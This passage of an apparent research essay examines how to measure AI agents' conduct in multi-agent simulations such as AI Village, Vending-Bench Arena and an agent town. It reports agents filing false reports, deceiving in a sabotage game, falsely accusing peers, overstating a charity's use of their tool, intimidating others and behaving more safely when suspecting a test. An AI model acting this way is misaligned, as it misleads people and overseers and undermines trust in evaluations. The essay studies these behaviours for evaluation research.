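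Kozobarich saw far more confusion than rivalry. Agents forgot what they had done, praised each other's plans until the plans became unworkable, and treated agreement as proof. AI Digest reports that they also built research collaborations with agents outside the Village, though they kept losing track of their own links. In the first season, GPT-4.1 wrote false reports about other agents' activities and abandoned tasks it had taken on, but gained nothing by doing so. AI Village's *Season 1 Recap* calls it "actively unhelpful", and the organisers eventually told it to go to sleep.

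Agents acted against each other mainly when a game required it. In one such game, agents building a computer game together each secretly rolled a die every day, and any agent that rolled a one had to hide a reference to an egg in the code. Tekofsky reports in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* that only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 deceived the group, each on its second attempt. GPT-5.1 forgot to sabotage anything, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. The instruction to deceive affected models very differently, as the profit goal did in the Arena.

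Suspicion of sabotage did more damage than the saboteurs did. A DeepSeek agent mistook GPT-5's badly indented code for a secret message, and the group voted GPT-5 out. The group also voted out an agent called Claude Code after a technical failure. The organisers confirmed that the failure was real, but the other agents let the vote stand. One recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". A false accusation in a memory file could count against an agent long after the game ended.

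Village agents also misled outsiders, apparently without planning to. They built a tool for checking whether people qualified for benefits and offered it to the charity Heifer International, which politely declined. The agents recorded this as a sign of approval, and by the end of the campaign they were telling others that the charity used the tool to check more than 100 million people. Andon Labs' test might not count the later versions of this claim as lies, because an agent that relied on its memory file might no longer have had an accurate record of the charity's reply.

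The Village differs from the Arena in its tasks, tools and models as well as its goals, so we can't tell whether the shared goal explains the lack of exploitation. Andon Labs could test this by scoring the competing vending machines on their combined balance. The agents would then have no reason to mislead or undercut each other, but they would have even more reason to fix prices, because overcharging customers would raise everyone's score.

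## How are coercion and collapse measured?

Vending-Bench Arena ranks agents by their final bank balance, so money earned by breaking a truce counts the same as money earned by stocking the right drinks. To measure coercion or collapse, researchers must record what agents did to each other and what was left afterwards. In their town simulation, Akkil and colleagues counted attacks and survivors and checked suspected lies against the town's records, but they did not systematically measure coercion. Their published figures also conflict on how many crimes the mixed town had and on which towns collapsed.

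Eleven indicators describe each town. In the table, *p* is the share of relationships of a given type, such as rival or best friend.

| Indicator | Formula | All-Claude town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Agents alive at the end, including any new ones | 10 | 3 |
| Public order | Successful punches, thefts and acts of arson | 0 | 352 |
| Voting conformity | Votes in favour ÷ all votes | 98% | Near 55% |
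| Space exploration | Buildings that at least three agents visited ÷ all buildings | 88% | 100% |
| Tool exploration | Legal tools that at least three agents used ÷ 117 | 73% | 82% |
| Public writing | Blog and billboard posts | 249 | 360 |
| Social ties | Declared relationships ÷ 90; types used ÷ 20; 1 − Σ*p*² | 0.36; 0.25; 0.65 | 0.38; 0.60; 0.81 |
| Economy | Gini coefficient; credits given per agent per day | 0.48; 0.81 | 0.59; 4.44 |
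| Constitution | New articles | 32 | 15 |
| Soft violations | Lies confirmed by records | 18 | 12 |
| New tools | Tools that agents designed and registered | 1 | 1 |

The mixed town scores higher than the all-Claude town on exploration, writing and trade, although seven of its agents died. Averaging the indicators could easily hide those deaths. The Gini coefficients are also hard to compare, because they cover only survivors and their maximum depends on the number of survivors. The all-Claude town's 0.48 is about half the maximum for ten agents, while the mixed town's 0.59 is nearly nine tenths of the maximum for three.

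### Counting prohibited acts

The public-order indicator is a running total of three kinds of tool call. Software can count these exactly, but a punch counts as much as a fire that closes a building for four hours. A running total also never falls, so people tend to judge a town by how steeply the line is rising. Deaths flatten the line by removing potential offenders, as in this invented town:

| Days | Agents alive | Crimes | Running total | Crimes per day | Crimes per living agent per day |
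|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| 6–10 | 3 | 45 | 145 | 9 | 3 |
| 11–15 | 1 | 20 | 165 | 4 | 4 |

The average living agent commits twice as many crimes a day at the end as at the start, although crime would appear to be levelling off on a chart.

Even the rate per living agent can be misleading. Suppose the three agents alive on day 6 had each committed three crimes a day from the start, and the seven that died had averaged about 1.6. The rate would then rise from 2 to 3 on day 6 without any agent changing its behaviour. To detect such a change, researchers need to compare each survivor's daily crimes before and after the deaths.

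The Gemini and Grok towns had much more similar crime rates than their totals suggest, with 4.6 crimes per living agent per day in Gemini's and at least 4.6 in Grok's.

The violation rate is an agent's prohibited actions divided by all its actions. In the mixed town, Flora and Mira took similar numbers of prohibited actions, 114 and 102, but Flora's rate was 7.8% and Mira's was 3.1% because Mira took more than twice as many actions overall. Thinking aloud and reading the billboard both count as actions, so an agent could lower its rate by taking more harmless actions without committing fewer violations. The rate also ignores opportunity, since an agent can't punch anyone when it is alone. A better denominator for punches would be the number of turns an agent spent within reach of another agent.

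### Threats that no indicator counted

Akkil and colleagues list the town's intimidation tool with punching, theft and arson as a tool for committing violations, but they left it out of the crime count. Their soft-violations indicator covers questionable acts carried out through ordinary speech, including blackmail and coercion ("vote for my proposal, or else"), but they have not yet measured it systematically. In the Grok town, Anchor used the intimidation tool to demand double repayment from Flora. This was one of the study's clearest attempts at coercion, and none of the eleven indicators recorded it.

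*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) rebuilt the town from its published prompts and logs and ran it with Grok agents. It does count intimidation as a crime, and intimidation made up most of the crime in its runs. Its crime totals therefore can't be compared with the original town's.

Counting uses of the intimidation tool would still not measure coercion, because some messages, like Kade's to Flora, demand nothing. Researchers would need to record which threats came with a demand, whether the victim complied, and what the threatener did after a refusal. They would also need a comparison:

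effect of the threat = compliance after a threat − compliance after the same request without one.

If agents hand over credits 30% of the time when threatened and 20% of the time when asked without a threat, the threats account for only ten percentage points of the 30%.

Classifying conflicts by how they end can also hide coercion. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three agents running on the same model, initially unaware of one another, each had to rewrite one shared program in a different programming language. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them by whether they ended in force, passivity, a truce or no settlement. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, but in some of those episodes one agent had first locked the others out and only later let them back in. Counting lockouts as well as endings would reveal this coercion.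 "Passivity" is ambiguous too, since an agent that gives up may be avoiding a fight or may have given in to an attack.

### Checking for lies

Agents have no dedicated tool for lying, so Akkil and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to screen all 70,489 actions in the five towns for lies. They then checked each suspected lie against the credit ledger, the voting records and the action log.

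| Town | Flagged as deception | Verified | False alarms | Could not be checked | Declared experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without this audit, the mixed town's figure would have been more than twice as high. Some of the false alarms were true accusations. One Gemini agent complained that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson. Both claims matched the records, but the model flagged the complaint as fabricated. Using the raw flags to penalise lying would therefore sometimes penalise agents for reporting crimes.

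The all-Claude town had no hard violations but the most verified deception, so crime counts alone are a poor way to judge a population. The comparison is unfair to Claude in two ways, though. Its ten agents all lived for 15 days, so they had more time to lie. They told 0.12 verified lies per agent per day, compared with at least 0.10 in Grok's short-lived town and 0.03 in Gemini's. Their lies were also unusually easy to verify, because nearly all were false claims of having no credits, which can be checked against the ledger in a way that lies about intentions can't.

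The audit probably missed other lies. The model received only fifty actions at a time and at most 300 characters of detail for each, so it could easily overlook a misleading omission or a contradiction with something said days earlier. It may also have been lenient towards the Gemini town, whose agents ran on a related model.

The results also depend on whether researchers count attempts or completed acts. Grok's agents made about 25 offers to buy votes, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed deals across all five towns, and one of those deals involved no credits. They found no completed bribes. For coercion, both counts would be useful, because even a failed threat is evidence about the agent that made it, and a successful one is also evidence about its victim.

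### Survival, stock and welfare

The number of agents alive at the end doesn't show when or why the others died. Grok's town lasted about four days and GPT-5-mini's up to seven, but both score zero. A more informative measure would be

days that agents lived ÷ (starting agents × days in the run).

Finding out why the agents died requires the logs, which Emergence AI has since released. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude from them that the agents appear to have died because they ran out of energy, not because of crime, and that agents died while still holding credits. They saw a similar pattern in their own rebuilt town. In three runs without enforcement, seven of the ten agents survived the run with 33 crimes, while most agents died in the other two, which had about four crimes between them.

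When agents share a stock, researchers can measure how long it lasts. In GovSim's lake, Piatti and colleagues define survival time as the last month with more than 5 tons of fish left, and the survival rate as the share of runs that reach month 12. They also calculate efficiency:

total catch ÷ (12 months × 50 tons),

up to a maximum of 1. A group that empties the lake in the first month catches 100 tons and scores 17%. A group that spreads the same 100 tons evenly over the year also scores 17%, yet its lake is full at the end. Efficiency alone can't distinguish ruin from excessive caution.

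Welfare efficiency, which Willis and colleagues use, compares the group's total payoff *U* with the worst and best possible totals:

(*U* − *U*min)/(*U*max − *U*min).

The table applies it to their harvest game with four agents, a capacity of 16 and 20 rounds.

| What the agents do | Group total | Welfare efficiency | Stock left, share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All take heavily from the start | 16 | 0% | 0% |
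| One takes heavily throughout | 115 | 65% | 46% |
| All hold back throughout | 160 | 95% | 100% |
| All hold back, then take heavily in the last round | 168 | 100% | 0% |

A perfect score means the agents have used up the entire stock, which doesn't hurt them because the game then ends. For a resource that people will need next year, the third row is better than the fourth. The 65% in the second row also doesn't show that the over-user collected twice as much as each of its neighbours. Researchers therefore need to report the remaining stock and each agent's share alongside welfare.

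A service can fail without any violence or theft, so a count of crimes won't reveal every failure. When Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth, the agents flooded it with programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Dividing accepted jobs by the number the system could have handled would reveal this failure.

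### Conflicting totals and labels

Akkil and colleagues reported 352 crimes in the mixed town in their announcement but 237 in their paper, a difference of 115. The paper's breakdown includes at least one threat, and the announcement's count excludes threats, so the paper's total omits at least 116 of the crimes counted in the announcement.

Flora's disputed fires don't account for the gap between the paper's total of 237 crimes and the other total of 352, because counting 56 fires instead of 28 would raise the paper's total only to 265. The two totals may come from different runs, since the researchers ran each town several times. We would expect about 260 crimes if mixing had no effect, so mixing seems to have made agents worse if the true figure is 352, and slightly better if it is 237.

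The deception audit has a smaller error. Akkil and colleagues report 12 verified lies in the mixed town but attribute ten to Gemini agents and three to Grok agents, which makes 13.

Their labels for the towns are inconsistent too. They define a town as collapsed if fewer than half of its starting agents are still operating before the 15 days are over. Three towns meet this definition, but they labelled only Grok's as collapsed. They called GPT-5-mini's town dysfunctional, a category they reserve for towns with an intact population, although all ten of its agents had died. They labelled the mixed town "complexity", a category for towns that fit none of the other descriptions, although only three of its agents survived.

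Hyland-Wood and colleagues use nearly the same threshold for collapse, fewer than five of ten agents alive at the end, and the mixed town collapsed by that measure too. Most of its agents died, but its common rules remained, since the survivors were still passing proposals late in the run.

### Repeating, rotating and varying the mix

One run of a town is a very small sample. Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran five towns with identical rules and recorded 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 crimes. Five more towns with slightly different rules had 21, 68, 46, 67 and 65, which is almost the same average. A single run of each version could have made either set of rules look far better.

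An experiment would need about 35 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rule that halved crime, assuming the whole town is the unit of analysis and results vary as much as they did in those ten runs. The ten runs lasted only three simulated days each. Hyland-Wood and colleagues fixed their hypotheses before the main runs of each study and reported every run, including those that stopped early. This was sensible, particularly because they designed the enforcement system they were testing.

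Their results also strengthen the case for rotating roles. In their second study, Anchor, whose role calls for conflict, committed 827 of 917 crimes. In the original mixed town, Anchor ran on Gemini and committed only three violations. The difference could come from the model, the neighbours or the rebuilt rules. If each role switches to the next model after each run, all four models can play all ten roles once in four runs. Each set of four runs would then need repeating.

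Researchers should also vary how many agents run on each model. The mixed town had only one combination, so it can't show whether trouble grows gradually as aggressive agents are added or starts suddenly at some threshold. Willis and colleagues could test every ratio of selfish to collective strategies because their strategies took little compute to run. A town takes too much compute for that, but testing zero, one, five, nine and ten agents on one of two models would still be informative.

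### Testing with unfamiliar partners

An agent may cooperate well with partners it knows and badly with strangers. Melting Pot, a 2021 set of tests for agents that learn by trial and error, therefore placed trained agents among partners they had never met. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to language models and reports on a contest held in 2024. The scenarios included haggling over fruit, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between two villages.

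In "resident" tests, copies of a contestant's agent form the majority and a few outsiders join them, which can show whether cooperation withstands an uncooperative minority. In "visitor" tests, the contestant's agent joins a majority that already has its own way of behaving. Contestants could practise in public scenarios, but the final scenarios used new settings and partners.

The 25 teams' agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Several contestants reported much higher scores in practice runs, which suggests that they had tuned their agents to familiar scenarios. Agents did worse in scenarios that required persuasion or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Every entry ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and teams wrote only the software around it, so the contest provides little evidence about how different developers' models treat each other. The organisers could test that by keeping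 the software the same and varying the model.

Piatti and colleagues ran something close to a resident test. Four GPT-4o agents shared a lake, pasture or river for three months, then a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and no knowledge of what the others had agreed. Across the three settings, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In one run, the newcomer took a lot at first, then cut back after the others talked to it. A version for mixed populations could add an agent from another developer with the same instructions as the residents.

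### Do agents behave differently in a test?

All of these measures apply to real use only if agents would act the same way there. Agents in the simulated town have good reason to act differently, because every prompt places them in "Emergence World, an agent civilization". Hyland-Wood and colleagues don't count their agents' crimes as a failure of the model, because the crimes were moves in a game.

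As with the vending-machine agents, an agent could behave worse if it believes its situation is a game and better if it believes it is a test. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents that each work for a different employee, counted these beliefs separately. Of 350 agents running on open-weight models, which anyone can download, about 90 said they suspected they were being evaluated. Another 38 treated their surroundings as simulated without suspecting a test. One employee's agent was suspicious in 26 of 70 runs, compared with an average of 16 for the others, so agents in the same population can disagree about whether their situation is real.

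*SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. All three open-weight models acted unsafely less often in episodes where their reasoning suggested that they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's unsafe rate was 24% with suspicion and 39% without. If suspicion caused the whole difference, the model's true unsafe rate would be 39%, and a test would measure 37.5% if the model was suspicious in a tenth of episodes and 25.5% if it was suspicious in nine tenths. However, suspicion may be more common in tasks where the safe choice is obvious. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in an evaluation where refusing might be correct, then carried out the dangerous instruction.

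Asking agents whether they think they are being tested is a poor way to detect suspicion. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) added such a question to its prompts and found that models treated the question as a sign of being evaluated. Researchers can instead look for suspicion that agents express unprompted, although this misses any suspicion that agents don't express.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 in real use, in ordinary evaluations and in simulated deployments. On three measures of awareness, the rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, much closer than the rates in ordinary safety evaluations. For mixed populations, researchers could give the same agents the same conflict twice, once as residents of a town and once as assistants sharing a working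 online service. If the agents steal credits in the town but not on the service, the town's crime count would be a poor predictor of their behavior as assistants.
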